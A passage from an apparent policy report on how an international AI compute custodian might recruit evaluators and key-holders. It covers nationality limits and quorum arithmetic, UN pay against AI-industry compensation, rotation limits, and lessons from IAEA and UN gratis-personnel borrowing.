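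This research gives good reason to expect governments to compete for posts at a custodian, but it doesn't show how much harm they would do after winning them. None of it tests whether officials favour their own countries, or whether a more varied staff does better work.

### What a custodian would gain and lose

The most practical argument for spreading posts across countries is that governments are more likely to accept decisions they had some part in making. A state whose company is refused a licence may suspect that its rivals arranged the refusal, especially if all the evaluators come from rival countries. Parizek and Stephen's results fit this argument, since an organization in the public eye has more reason to look representative. But their study measured who was on the staff and did not test whether states obeyed the organization's decisions.

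Governments act as if representation matters. In a UN committee debate in March 2025, the Gulf states complained that they had too few staff, and the Group of 77 wanted more balance in senior posts. According to the United Nations, the American delegate promised to defend the desirable ranges against "equitable geographic representation", a looser idea that the delegate called vague and discriminatory. The United States has an interest in keeping the ranges, because they entitle it to over a hundred more posts than it has.

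A staff drawn from many countries should also know more. In 1947 the General Assembly wanted the Secretariat to avoid the "undue predominance of national practices" and to draw on the technical competence of all members. At a custodian, an evaluator who had trained models in China might recognize methods that developers there use to get more out of weaker chips. An inspector who could read a data centre's maintenance log in the original language might notice an entry that a translator had missed. But people of different nationalities can still think alike. The IAEA's inspectors came from many countries and still shared the belief that checking declared material was their whole job.

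The main drawback of distributing posts geographically is a smaller choice of candidates, which matters more when the skill is rare. The IAEA receives an average of 142 applications for each Professional vacancy. Suppose 150 people apply for a post and a nationality rule excludes 80% of them regardless of ability. If 30 of the applicants are good enough, the rule will almost certainly leave at least one of them. If only three are good enough, there is a 51% chance that it will exclude all three.

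Geographical targets can also increase pressure from governments. At every vacancy, a state below its range can present a political request for its candidate as a matter of fairness. Under the UN's formula, China and the United States are well below their ranges, so the two governments with the most to gain from controlling a custodian could be among the first to use this argument. Officials who owe their posts to such pressure may feel the divided loyalty that worried the founders of the UN. A custodian could reduce the pressure by having its panel assess candidates without knowing their nationality, and by publishing afterwards how it applied the geographical rules.

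### Where the AI experts are

Possible evaluators are concentrated in the United States and China. Scher and colleagues counted contributors at six leading developers. If a custodian hired 70 evaluators in proportion to those counts, 56 would come from the American companies and 14 from the Chinese ones.

The UN's formula would produce a very different staff. In October 2024 the midpoints for the United States and China were about 12.5% and 9.5% of the posts. A staff of 70 evaluators would then include nine Americans and seven Chinese. The other 54 would have to come from the remaining 191 member states, where none of the six developers is based.

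| 70 evaluators | United States | China | All other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to contributors, by home country of the developer | 56 | 14 | 0 |
| In proportion to UN midpoints | 9 | 7 | 54 |

The task is easier than it looks from the table, because the first row is classified by employer and the second by citizenship. Many researchers at American companies are citizens of other countries, and some work in those companies' offices abroad. A custodian could fill many of the 54 posts with Indian, British or Canadian citizens who had worked at an American laboratory.

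Such appointments would meet a nationality target but do little to make the custodian independent of the companies. An evaluator who was born in Shanghai, holds a Canadian passport and has spent ten years at a company in California counts as Canadian, even if they still have ties to that company. For these posts, a limit on how many evaluators come from any one company would probably matter more than a limit by nationality, but the custodian could apply both.

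A strict proportional rule would therefore be a mistake for evaluators. A regional target, with training posts for people from countries that have few experts, would let the custodian widen its pool of candidates over time without leaving posts empty in its first years.

### Nationality limits on keys

Key-holders are a better case for a strict limit. There are very few of them, each has a direct share in every decision, and many countries have cryptographers who could do the job. The International Court of Justice already applies such a limit to its fifteen judges, no two of whom may have the same nationality.

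If the custodian has nine key-holders and a quorum of six, any six can approve a request, and any four can block one by refusing to sign, because only five are left. Limiting each state to three nationals among the nine would prevent any government from approving or blocking a request through its own nationals alone.

This protection fails as soon as two states act together. Two allies with three key-holders each have six between them, enough to approve a request against the wishes of the other three. Lower limits help, but only up to a point:

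| Limit per state | Two allied states | Three allied states | Four allied states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 6 keys: can approve and block | 9 keys: can approve and block | 9 keys: can approve and block |
| Two | 4 keys: can block | 6 keys: can approve and block | 8 keys: can approve and block |
| One | 2 keys: can do neither | 3 keys: can do neither | 4 keys: can block |

NATO, the Western military alliance, has 32 members, so all nine key-holders could come from NATO countries even with a limit of one per state. The custodian would therefore also need a limit for groups of allies.

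The largest group of key-holders the custodian can safely allow depends on the quorum. With a quorum of five, it takes five of the nine key-holders either to approve a request or to block it, so groups of up to four are safe. A quorum of six makes improper approvals harder, but four key-holders could then block a request, so the largest safe group falls to three.

The obvious groups to use are the five regional ones that UN members use for elections: Africa, Asia-Pacific, Eastern Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Western Europe and others. Even if posts are spread evenly across these groups, allied countries could hold enough keys to control decisions. Suppose four groups have two key-holders each and the fifth has one. If the Eastern European key-holders come from Poland and Romania, and the Western ones from France and Canada, NATO countries hold four keys and can block any request.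 If the two Asia-Pacific key-holders also come from Japan and South Korea, American allies hold six keys and can approve requests on their own.

Grouping key-holders by political alignment would give better protection. Three could come from the United States and its allies, three from China and its closest partners, and three from states outside both camps. With a quorum of six, every approval would need signatures from at least two groups, and no group could block a request alone.

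Washington and Beijing might reject this because it would remove the veto that the draft treaty gives each of them. If each camp had four key-holders, a request would need at least one signature from each camp, so either could block it. But that would leave only one key for the rest of the world, which would weaken the case for an international body. The member states would also have to agree on which camp each country belongs to, and revise the list when alliances change.

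Empty seats weaken any of these limits. With one seat vacant, eight key-holders remain and three refusals can block a request, so a state or group with three keys gains a veto the rules were meant to deny it. The custodian could prevent this by appointing a deputy for each key-holder in advance, from the same group but a different country.

The rules would also have to define nationality carefully. A person with two passports should count towards the limit for both countries, and someone who recently gave up a citizenship may still have parents in that country whom the government could threaten. Nationality limits protect the custodian best against governments that work openly through their own citizens. They protect less against an intelligence service that bribes or blackmails key-holders, because it can target panel members from any country.

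## UN pay and the market for machine-learning experts

A custodian can apply nationality limits only to people who want to work there. Many of the people it needs already have well-paid jobs, and it would probably use the UN pay scale, which governments designed for civil servants.

### How the UN sets a salary

The UN and most of its agencies share a set of pay rules called the common system, which the International Civil Service Commission (ICSC) manages. The ICSC says one purpose of the system is to keep agencies from competing with each other for staff.

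The general level of UN pay follows the Noblemaire principle, which dates from a 1921 report. Under this principle, international officials should earn at least as much as officials in the best-paid national civil service, since otherwise nationals of that country would have little reason to join. The benchmark is currently the US federal civil service. Each year the ICSC compares the net pay of UN officials in New York with that of US federal employees in similar jobs in Washington, adjusting for living costs. UN pay should be 10% to 20% higher, partly because UN staff live abroad. If rising prices in New York would push the margin above 17%, the ICSC holds pay down. In July 2026 the margin was exactly 17%, according to ICSC (2026).

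All duty stations use the same base salary scale. ICSC's *Salary scale for the Professional and higher categories* lists a 2026 gross salary of $122,691 for an official at step VI of grade P-4, about halfway up the grade. The UN deducts an internal tax called staff assessment, which is 17% of the first $50,000, 24% of the next $50,000 and 30% of the $50,000 after that. For this official, the deduction is $27,307, which leaves a net salary of $95,384. The net salary at the same step of P-5 is $112,861.

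The UN then adds a post adjustment, a percentage that varies by city with local prices and exchange rates. *Post adjustment classification memo for April 2026* (Balde, 2026) gives 54.2% for Vienna, and *Post adjustment classification memo for May 2026* (Pagan, 2026) gives 90.7% for Geneva. A P-4 at step VI therefore earns about $147,000 in Vienna ($95,384 × 1.542) and about $182,000 in Geneva. A P-5 earns $174,000 in Vienna and $215,000 in Geneva.

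Most countries don't tax UN salaries. The United States taxes its own nationals, but a UN fund reimburses them, so they take home the same as their colleagues. Staff also contribute to their pensions, and a P-4 at step VI pays $1,414 a month, according to *Impact on the post adjustment classification of duty stations* (Pagan, 2026).

Allowances favour people with families. A dependent spouse adds 6% to net pay, and each child adds $2,929 a year, an amount that hasn't changed for 14 years. Staff who live outside their home country can also claim back part of their children's school fees, on average about $14,000 per child. A P-4 in Vienna with a dependent spouse and two children at an international school might therefore receive around $190,000 in all. A single 28-year-old researcher would get none of these allowances and would probably start at the bottom of P-3, on about $110,000.

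### The same pay in San Francisco

Companies quote salaries before tax, so comparing them directly with UN pay makes the UN look less competitive than it is. The table shows roughly what salary a single person in San Francisco would need in 2026 to take home the same amount as UN staff, after federal and California income tax and payroll taxes. It ignores pension contributions and differences in living costs.

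| Post (step VI, single) | Net UN pay | Equivalent San Francisco salary |
|---|---|---|
| P-4, Vienna | $147,000 | $225,000 |
| P-5, Vienna | $174,000 | $275,000 |
| P-4, Geneva | $182,000 | $290,000 |
| P-5, Geneva | $215,000 | $355,000 |

On salary alone, the UN isn't hopelessly behind AI companies. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic typically advertised salaries of about $300,000 to $500,000 a year for research engineers and somewhat less for security engineers. A P-5 in Geneva takes home as much as a research engineer in the lower part of that range.

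Most of the difference in pay comes from shares. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. A few very large grants may account for much of that average, so a more cautious example is a researcher who receives $400,000 in salary and another $400,000 in shares each year. After tax, the salary leaves about $239,000 and the whole package about $437,000. The package is worth three times the pay of a P-4 in Vienna and twice that of a P-5 in Geneva, though the shares could multiply in value or lose it before the researcher can sell them.

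Some offers are far larger. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had tried to recruit OpenAI staff with signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times reported that summer that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. Someone that age might not have enough experience for a P-3 post under UN rules. But very few people get such offers, and a custodian doesn't need to compete for those people, because someone can judge whether a company has described its training run honestly without being able to invent the method.

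The gap is also much smaller for some of the custodian's jobs. In much of Europe a university professor takes home less than a P-4 in Vienna, so a cryptographer who left a professorship to become a key-holder might get a pay rise. Pay is mainly an obstacle to recruiting evaluators and hardware-security engineers, whose skills AI and chip companies want.

### Why the benchmark doesn't help

Under the Noblemaire principle, UN pay is set by comparison with another civil service, not with private companies. If a US federal official who understands frontier AI earns a third of what a company would pay, the UN would pay 17% more than the official earns, which is still far less than the company would. Raising the margin from 17% to its upper limit of 20% would give a P-4 in Vienna about $3,800 more a year. To match the package in the example, pay would have to rise by nearly 200%.

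Basing UN pay on a different country's civil service wouldn't close the gap with AI companies. The ICSC looked for a better-paid civil service than the American one in 2025 and found none. Cash pay was 25.4% below the American level in Austria and 28.0% below it in France. The ICSC didn't consider Switzerland, Norway, Belgium or Singapore, because they were ineligible under its method. One of them might have raised the UN scale a little, but not enough to match what AI companies pay in shares.

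The Commission also compared UN pay with pay at two international organizations that recruit similar people, and found that net pay was 26.0% higher at the OECD and 30.2% higher at the World Bank. These comparisons do not affect UN pay. Some commissioners doubted that they should report the results to the General Assembly, arguing that the figures could hurt morale and that richer organizations and private companies could be expected to pay more.

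Matching company pay would cost a custodian relatively little. Raising the take-home pay of 70 evaluators from $147,000 to $437,000 would add about $20 million a year to its salary bill, slightly more than the $17.5 million needed to rent 1,000 H100 chips for a year at $2 an hour each. Tax exemption would let the custodian match a company's $800,000 package for little more than half the money. The main obstacle is that evaluators would then earn far more than the head of the organization, and every other agency would face demands for the same pay.

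### Attempts to pay more for scarce skills

The American government sometimes makes exceptions to its own pay scale. Since 2021, its Department of Homeland Security has hired some cybersecurity specialists under a separate pay system because it couldn't attract enough of them on ordinary terms. The UN has followed the ordinary American scale more closely than it has followed such exceptions.

The UN common system has one scheme for this problem, but agencies have hardly used it. In 2015 the General Assembly allowed organizations to pay a recruitment incentive to experts in highly specialized fields if they couldn't otherwise attract a suitable person. A review in 2020 found that only the UN Development Programme (UNDP) had paid it. Two years later, the International Civil Service Commission (ICSC) asked every organization in the common system and found two more cases. The World Intellectual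 Property Organization (WIPO) had paid a software developer in Geneva $17,500 in three instalments, and UNICEF, the UN children's fund, had paid a partnerships specialist in Washington $15,000. The WIPO incentive is about a tenth of a P-4's current annual pay in Geneva.

Personnel managers told the Commission that low use was normal for a tool meant for rare cases, and that many organizations had to change their financial and staff rules before they could use it. Some commissioners thought managers were unsure what counted as a highly specialized field.

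Staff federations also objected to the incentive. One doubted that a job advertised worldwide could attract nobody willing to work in Geneva. Another feared that richer organizations would outbid poorer ones, and a third worried that candidates would use the incentive to negotiate, which tends to benefit men. A commissioner pointed out that the two latest recipients both came from developed countries, Britain and the United States. A custodian would probably face the same objection, because most of its candidates for special pay would have worked for American companies.

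None of the three organizations that paid the incentive gets most of its income from compulsory contributions by member states. WIPO earns most of its income from fees, while UNDP and UNICEF rely on voluntary funding. Three payments are too few to establish a pattern, but managers who don't depend on governments for most of their budget might plausibly find it easier to pay a premium. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a custodian would depend on compulsory contributions.

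The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) expected to need the incentive more often. Candidates were turning down more of its offers, more of its staff were leaving, and people with digital skills were getting harder to find. ICAO's representative told the Commission that the organization might always find people to hire but could not be sure of their quality.

The Commission left the question to a wider review of pay and benefits, which it finished in July 2026. The published summary listed changes to family support, education grants, mobility payments, rent subsidies and pay for teleworkers, but no special rates for scarce skills. One premise of the review was that costs should be contained. The General Assembly had also asked for options to lower the margin over American pay. The Commission proposed to respond to that request in 2028 and to freeze net pay in New York until the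 end of that year. If prices there rose by 3% a year, the freeze would cut purchasing power by about 7%, and some of the effect would reach staff in other cities through their post adjustments. The General Assembly, which makes the final decision, was due to consider the proposals in its autumn session.

The staff federation FICSA argued in *ICSC agrees on the changes it will recommend to the General Assembly* (2026) that the freeze would damage morale and weaken organizations' ability to do their work. A few weeks earlier, FICSA's *UN Pay and Benefits Review Reaches Next Stage* (2026) had cited a Commission paper comparing total pay and benefits in 25 cities. US federal officials received more than UN staff in 21 of them. FICSA represents the staff whose pay is at stake, so it had reason to pick out this result, but if the comparison is sound, the UN may be missing even its own modest target.

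Managers can also place a recruit in a higher grade. Moving from P-4 to P-5 raises pay by 18%, but the UN normally requires ten years' experience for P-5, which many AI researchers don't have. Even an Under-Secretary-General, the highest rank on the scale, would take home about $267,000 in Vienna.

A custodian inside the common system could not safely ignore these limits. In a resolution on the 2025 pay report, the General Assembly warned organizations that disregarding its pay decisions could jeopardize their claim to the system's benefits, including the joint pension fund (summarized in FICSA 2026). A custodian that wants to pay evaluators several times the normal rate would therefore do better to secure that right in its founding treaty than to ask for an exemption later.

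### Employers with more freedom over pay

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) sets its own pay scale. Unlike the UN, it takes account of pay at private financial and industrial firms as well as public bodies, because it must compete with banks for the same economists. If the UN matched the World Bank, which pays 30.2% more, a P-4 in Vienna would earn about $191,000, still less than half the example package.

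CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, also sets its own pay. New staff normally start on fixed-term contracts and later compete for a smaller number of indefinite posts, so their jobs are at first no more secure than those at the IAEA. Engineers who could earn more at a technology company apply anyway, often because they want to work on machines that exist nowhere else. A custodian would have a similar attraction, because its evaluators would see how several rival companies train their models.

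The closest national comparison is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs with total pay of £65,000 to £145,000, combining an ordinary civil-service salary with a special technical allowance. At the top of the range, the allowance was larger than the salary. After British tax, the highest figure would come to about £89,000, or $118,000 at $1.33 to the pound, well below what a P-4 earns in Vienna.

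The institute has nevertheless recruited people whom AI companies would be glad to employ. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. This is good evidence that a public body can attract experts for much less than companies pay, but weaker evidence that a custodian in Vienna could do the same, because Google DeepMind is based in London and its researchers can join the institute without moving. A few well-known recruits also don't show how many people turned the institute down or how long those who joined will stay.

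The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces EU rules on general-purpose AI models, has less freedom. It hires on the EU's ordinary pay scales and normally has to choose EU citizens. Many of its technology specialists are contract agents, who can generally stay no more than six years. When the office opened in 2024, the Commission planned for more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators, so the total doesn't show how many people there can assess a training run.

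The UN could address its difficulty with an allowance like the British one. An official would have the same grade and basic salary as colleagues, plus a payment for a scarce skill. The organization could reduce that payment if the skill became common. The UN's recruitment incentive is similar in principle but has paid individual recruits only $15,000 to $17,500, while the British allowance reaches about £76,000 every year.

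### What else puts candidates off

Better pay wouldn't help much if good candidates gave up before the custodian made an offer. An AI company can often fill a post within a few weeks of advertising it, whereas the IAEA still needed 23 weeks in 2011. JIU's *Review of Staff Recruitment Policies and Practices* (2026) found that hiring across the UN system was still slow and cumbersome, with incompatible computer systems and too few personnel staff. Candidates with other offers are the most likely to drop out of a long process, and they are often the ones the organization wants most.

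It is hard to tell from the IAEA's figures whether posts stay empty for lack of applicants or for some other reason. According to the GAO, fewer than 10% of applicants for the agency's inspector posts in 2004 were well qualified. The agency averaged 142 applications per Professional vacancy between June 2023 and June 2025, but this average covers all kinds of jobs and doesn't measure the applicants' quality. A vacancy for a lawyer or a press officer may attract several hundred people, and one for an enrichment specialist perhaps a dozen.

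The IAEA received 8,157 applications from countries with too few staff in the secretariat, and recommended 131 of these applicants for appointment, or about one in 62. It offered jobs to 41% of those it recommended. The low recommendation rate could mean that most applicants were unsuitable, or just that each vacancy had several good candidates for one place.

The IAEA was delaying some recruitment to save money, so the number of empty posts doesn't show that pay is too low either. The rest of the UN has similar budget problems. FICSA's *51st Session of the High Level Committee on Management* (2026) reports that the UN system's workforce shrank by about 12% between 2024 and 2025 and that its revenue could fall by 21% between 2024 and 2027. Candidates who read about these cuts may reasonably doubt that a UN contract is secure, regardless of the pay.

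A senior post doesn't seem to guarantee a strong field of applicants either. In 2026 the OPCW reopened its search for a director of verification, who oversees how it checks states' declarations, to attract more candidates. OPCW's *Director, Verification (D-2) (Re-opened)* requires at least 15 years' experience and offers a three-year contract at about $191,000 a year, roughly the take-home pay from a $305,000 salary in San Francisco. The notice doesn't explain why the first round fell short, but the pay, the short contract and the small number of people with the right background are all plausible reasons.

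Moving abroad is a separate obstacle. The UN pays an average of about $19,000 to ship a family's furniture, but can't replace the career of a spouse who has to give up a job. This matters more for a custodian with a single headquarters than for AI companies, which have offices in several cities. The custodian could let evaluators do some work from secure offices elsewhere, though each new site would give intelligence services another target.

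Researchers also want computing power. An evaluator who only reads other people's code will gradually lose the ability to judge it, and good candidates will know this. The custodian would need its own cluster so that staff could repeat parts of a company's training run and try out new methods. A few thousand chips could help recruitment as much as a large pay rise, and would also make the evaluators better at their work.

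Belief in the purpose of the job also helps recruitment. In the ICSC's recent survey, UN staff reported that things other than money had attracted them to the system, but the survey left out everyone who had refused UN pay. Enough AI researchers are concerned about the technology's risks that the British institute has been able to recruit from among them. But a custodian that hired only people with strong views on AI risk would have trouble convincing companies that it was neutral.

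### How a seven-year limit changes an offer

A candidate who compares a custodian's offer with a company's has to think about what happens when the job ends. Suppose an engineer could take home *w* dollars a year elsewhere. After *T* years the limit forces the engineer out. Finding a new job takes *v* years without pay, and for *n* years after that the engineer earns a fraction *d* less than before, because some skills have gone out of date. Spread over the time at the custodian, the yearly cost of having to leave is:

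*w* × (*v* + *dn*) / *T*

If the engineer could take home $240,000 a year elsewhere, but after leaving needs six months to find work and then earns 10% less than that for five years, the total loss is $240,000. Under a seven-year limit, this comes to about $34,000 for each year of service, equivalent to a 23% pay cut for a P-4 in Vienna. These numbers are guesses, but they illustrate why an organization that makes people leave may have to pay more than one that doesn't.

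The true comparison is often worse, because the first contract is usually for three years and the organization need not extend it. If the engineer has to leave after three years, the same loss comes to $80,000 a year, more than half the Vienna salary. A fourteen-year term would reduce it to about $17,000 a year. If an unpaid two-year ban on working for AI companies left the engineer with no income for those two years, the cost under a seven-year limit would rise from $34,000 to $86,000 a year.

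Pensions add to the disadvantage. Members of the UN pension fund who leave with less than five years' service get only a lump sum based on their own contributions, not a pension. The fund also credits later years more generously. A pension is worth 11% of average final pay after seven years' service and about 46% after 25. An engineer of 45 will probably care about this, though a young researcher may not.

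The limit matters little to some people. A 28-year-old researcher who never meant to stay longer than four years loses nothing under a seven-year limit. A 58-year-old engineer would reach the limit at 65, which is also the retirement age. Others have made enough from company shares to choose a job without much regard to pay, and after several years at a leading AI company they may be among the most able candidates. They would have to sell those shares before judging their former employer's requests.

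A rotation limit most deters people in their late thirties and forties who have families, specialized skills and twenty years of work ahead of them. The UN's allowances are also most generous for this group. A custodian that kept both the limit and the allowances would be paying extra to attract these experts while telling them that they could not stay.

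## Borrowing experts from governments and companies

A secretariat that can't match an expert's pay can ask the expert's employer to lend them and keep paying their salary. For decades, governments have lent specialists to the IAEA, and their laboratories have analysed its samples and built its instruments. A compute custodian could get the same kinds of help, and could also give some of the work to AI systems. Borrowing experts avoids the UN's pay limits, but whoever pays them may gain influence over their work.

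### Who pays and who directs the work

A cost-free expert works inside a secretariat while a government or institution pays the salary. A seconded official's employer releases them for a fixed period and keeps their old post open, and the secretariat usually pays the salary. Consultants sell their time for a defined task. A secretariat can also send the work to a national laboratory, a panel of part-time scientists or a company.

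| Arrangement | Who pays | Who directs the work | Whose interests it may serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-free expert | The lending government or institution | The secretariat, though the lender can end the loan | The lender's |
| Secondment | Usually the secretariat | The secretariat | Those of the employer holding the old post open |
| Consultant | The secretariat | The secretariat, through an agreed task | Those of other clients, past and future |
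| National laboratory | Its own government | The laboratory, once its government accepts the task | The government's research and security aims |
| Part-time panel | The members' main employers | The members themselves | Those of the employers |
| Company contract | The secretariat | The company, within the contract | The company's, including its other customers |

The custodian would have less control over outside experts than over its own engineers, though the outsiders might behave well. This would matter if one of them found a weakness while testing the lock on a new chip for the custodian. An engineer on loan from a national laboratory might tell colleagues at home first, and an intelligence service there would value the information. A consultant might hope to sell the chipmaker a repair. If the custodian had hired the chipmaker to do the testing, the company would have a commercial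 reason to play the flaw down.

### What governments lend the IAEA

The IAEA's cost-free experts have skills that its staff lack or that its regular budget can't cover, and they stay for one to seven years, according to the GAO's 2024 review of nuclear safeguards. In 2022, voluntary contributions paid for 35 of them in the safeguards programme, along with 24 junior professional officers, early-career recruits on posts of about two years. Their work included nuclear fuel cycle analysis, training and data evaluation.

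The IAEA asks for most other help as separate tasks. In 2022 it had 410 of these under way with 22 national and regional support programmes. The United States had accepted 105, the European Commission 35 and China three. The IAEA sets its own priorities, but a committee of four American agencies, chaired by the Department of Energy, decides which requests the United States will accept and fund.

American money matters just as much. In 2004 the United States gave the safeguards programme $12.3 million in cash, 71% of all voluntary cash contributions, and an estimated $27.2 million in technical support, according to the GAO's 2005 report. In 2022 it gave $17.6 million in cash, 64% of the total, and $13.1 million in kind. The technical support figures are not directly comparable, because by 2022 the GAO was counting research at American laboratories and some other help separately, at $103.4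 million.

This dependence arose partly because the IAEA couldn't always offer analysts competitive salaries. It filled critical gaps with consultants, cost-free experts and interns, most of them from the United States. The agency's age limit applied even to cost-free experts, so the United States had to employ the environmental-sampling expert as a consultant, at an extra cost of $56,000 over two years.

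National laboratories can do work that no individual expert could, but they can be slow. In 2007 the IAEA proposed a system to check uranium cylinders without an inspector present. Two American laboratories developed analysis methods with domestic research funds, and the agency formally asked for a prototype in 2013 and received it in February 2022. If a custodian waited fifteen years for a tool to recognize disguised training runs, the tool would be designed for methods that developers had long abandoned.

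The IAEA pays its consultants itself, unlike the experts it borrows. In June 2025 it had 280 consultants, about one for every four regular Professional staff, up from 248 two years earlier. Developing countries supplied 44% of the consultants but only 35% of the regular staff, so short contracts may spread work more widely among countries than regular posts do.

The IAEA engages consultants as individuals, not as representatives of an institution, and gives each a specific task with an end date. It has strengthened the contract terms on conflicts of interest, including possible commercial advantage, and tells hiring managers to look for conflicts when they select people. The agency's 2025 staffing report does not give the number of conflicts found or candidates rejected, so outsiders can't tell how strictly managers apply the rules. A custodian would find the rules harder to apply, because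 companies applying for licences would be recent or likely future clients of many of the best candidates.

Lenders also have their own aims. In October 2008 the Brookhaven office that administers American support to IAEA safeguards held a workshop on getting more Americans into the safeguards department. *Next Generation Safeguards Initiative Workshop On Enhanced Recruiting for International Safeguards* (Pepper, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2009) lists the workshop's recommendations. The workshop recommended that the United States identify posts "important to U.S. interests", estimate when they would fall vacant, and keep a list of candidates who could fill them over the next twenty years. It also recommended that the United States consider using cost-free posts to make candidates better known inside the agency and so improve their chances of a regular job.

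This shows that a government can treat an expert it lends for free as an investment in future influence, an opportunity that countries don't have if they can't afford to lend anyone. None of this is improper, and the same workshop also wanted to help Americans return to work in the United States after their time in Vienna, which would make them less anxious about their next job.

The IAEA does set one firm limit, which is that it pays for inspections and inspectors' salaries only from compulsory contributions, because voluntary contributions might stop. The GAO found that this rule, together with member states' reluctance to let the regular budget grow faster than inflation, limits how many inspectors the agency can employ. The rule also means that no single government pays an inspector's salary.

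### The UN's borrowed officers

UN peacekeeping went much further in borrowing staff in the 1990s. Missions had expanded to about 80,000 troops in 18 places, and headquarters had too few people to run them. In 1993 the General Assembly encouraged the Secretary-General to invite governments to lend qualified staff, whom the UN called "gratis personnel". Governments paid their salaries, and the UN provided offices, photocopying and basic support, as a UN spokesman explained in the Group of 77's *G-77 seeks to phase out "gratis personnel" as soon as possible*.

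By October 1996 the UN had 442 people on such loans, not counting the interns and technical-cooperation experts it had long accepted. The United Nations' *Summary Record of the 50th Meeting* (1997), which covers a debate in the Assembly's budget committee, lists 141 of them at peacekeeping headquarters, mostly military officers. Another 112 worked for UNSCOM, the commission dismantling Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, and 87 for the war-crimes tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda.

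Most gratis officers came from rich countries, partly because keeping an officer in New York was expensive. McClure and Orlov (1999), in *Is the UN Peacekeeping Role in Eclipse?*, counted 111 of them in the peacekeeping department in June 1997. NATO members had sent 69, Argentina, Australia and Brazil had sent 19, and the rest of the world had sent 23. Yet developing countries were supplying a growing share of the troops these officers helped direct.

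Developing states objected on several grounds in the March 1997 debate. Pakistan pointed out that 125 of the department's 143 military staff were on loan, and argued that a few governments were in effect running it. The officers were not subject to the staff regulations or to the Charter's ban on taking instructions from governments. Some had gone on to regular UN jobs, which the Group of 77 regarded as a way around proper recruitment. When the Secretariat asked lending governments to put forward candidates for vacant posts, some replied that they would rather lend people. Pakistan also said that the UN was bearing a third of the cost of the officers, who were supposed to be free.

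Delegates disagreed most sharply over information. Cuba accused some governments of using staff loans to infiltrate the Secretariat, influence its decisions and learn about sensitive matters. The American delegate, defending the system, counted much the same flow of information among its benefits, saying that borrowed staff gained insight into the UN and took it home to their governments.

The American delegate's argument about the officers' competence was stronger. Only serving officers had up-to-date military experience, and ordinary recruitment might not have found them in time. McClure and Orlov added that the officers could speak their minds because their careers didn't depend on UN patronage. McClure and Orlov were writing in the journal of the US Army War College, so they may have been sympathetic to military staff, but their point is a good one. A borrowed expert can be more independent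 of the secretariat than its own staff are, though these officers still depended on their own armies for promotion.

In September 1997 the UN General Assembly adopted *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1997), which declared that gratis personnel were no substitute for staff in authorized posts and that the UN should not seek them to save money. All gratis personnel had to leave except in two cases, which the United Nations' *Phasing out the use of gratis personnel in the Secretariat* (1997) sets out. The Secretary-General could borrow people for a limited time for very specialized work that nobody in the organization could do. The UN could also borrow them for urgent work on a new or expanded mandate until the Assembly had decided on the mandate's funding.

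### What happened when they left

The peacekeeping department then had 130 gratis staff. The Secretary-General warned that a sudden mass withdrawal would seriously jeopardize its work and proposed to finish withdrawing them by the end of 1999. In April 1998, the head of peacekeeping, Bernard Miyet, promised that they would leave a year sooner and that 106 replacement posts would be open to candidates from all countries (meeting summary in United Nations, 1998). According to McClure and Orlov, the department hoped that early departures would persuade developing states to vote for the new posts, and it didn't consult the governments that had lent the officers.

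The budget committee doubted that the department needed so many people, and settled on a deadline of 28 February 1999. The department still had 100 gratis staff at the end of September 1998, equal to a third of its regular staff, and 43 of them had served for two years or more, according to the United Nations' *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1998). The Assembly had barred former gratis staff from UN posts for six months to stop loans from leading straight to jobs, but the rule also stopped the UN from keeping people it needed. The Yugoslavia tribunal asked for exceptions because its borrowed investigators and lawyers had unique knowledge of cases in preparation, and the Secretary-General approved 17.

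The department met the deadline, but accounts of the handover differ. According to United Nations records, Miyet told member states that the department had recruited replacements with unprecedented speed and due regard for geography. McClure and Orlov described a badly coordinated transition, with little or no overlap between departing officers and their replacements. The United Nations (1999) reported that one delegation thought in March 1999 that efficiency had not suffered noticeably, but that was only a month after the last departures.

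In August 2000, the United Nations published a report by an expert panel on peace operations, chaired by the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi. The panel observed that lost capacity and experience can take a long time to rebuild, as the department had "painfully learned in the past two years". The military staff at headquarters had only 32 authorized posts to support 27,365 troops in the field. Six of these were new posts for military planners, and some of those six were still empty.

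The departures were not the only cause. The panel's budget figures count gratis staff as if the UN had paid them in full, so they show roughly how much support headquarters lost:

| July to June | Peacekeeping budget | Headquarters support | Support as share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–98 | $912 million | $52.8 million | 5.8% |
| 1998–99 | $813 million | $41.0 million | 5.0% |
| 1999–2000 | $1,417 million | $41.7 million | 2.9% |
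| 2000–01 (estimate) | $2,582 million | $50.2 million | 1.9% |

Headquarters support fell by 22% in the year the officers left. The peacekeeping budget then more than tripled in two years, largely because of new missions in Kosovo and East Timor and the expansion of others. Even if support had stayed at $52.8 million, it would have been only 2.0% of the budget in 2000–01. The department lost experience in the phase-out just before it needed more, but the new missions would have overstretched it anyway.

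The United Nations' *Non Uniformed Government Provided Personnel Guidelines* (2015) still treat borrowing specialists from governments as a way to get expertise for field missions. The danger for a custodian is relying on loans as the normal way to staff a core function. Members who feel excluded may then insist that the borrowed staff leave, and the custodian would have no trained replacements.

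### Unpaid advice and part-time custody

The UN has taken a different approach to AI expertise it can't afford, using experts who keep their other jobs and receive no UN salary. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel assesses research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military field, and its reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it.

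More than 2,600 people applied for the 40 places. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the Secretary-General's selection by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel was to present its first report in July at a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva.

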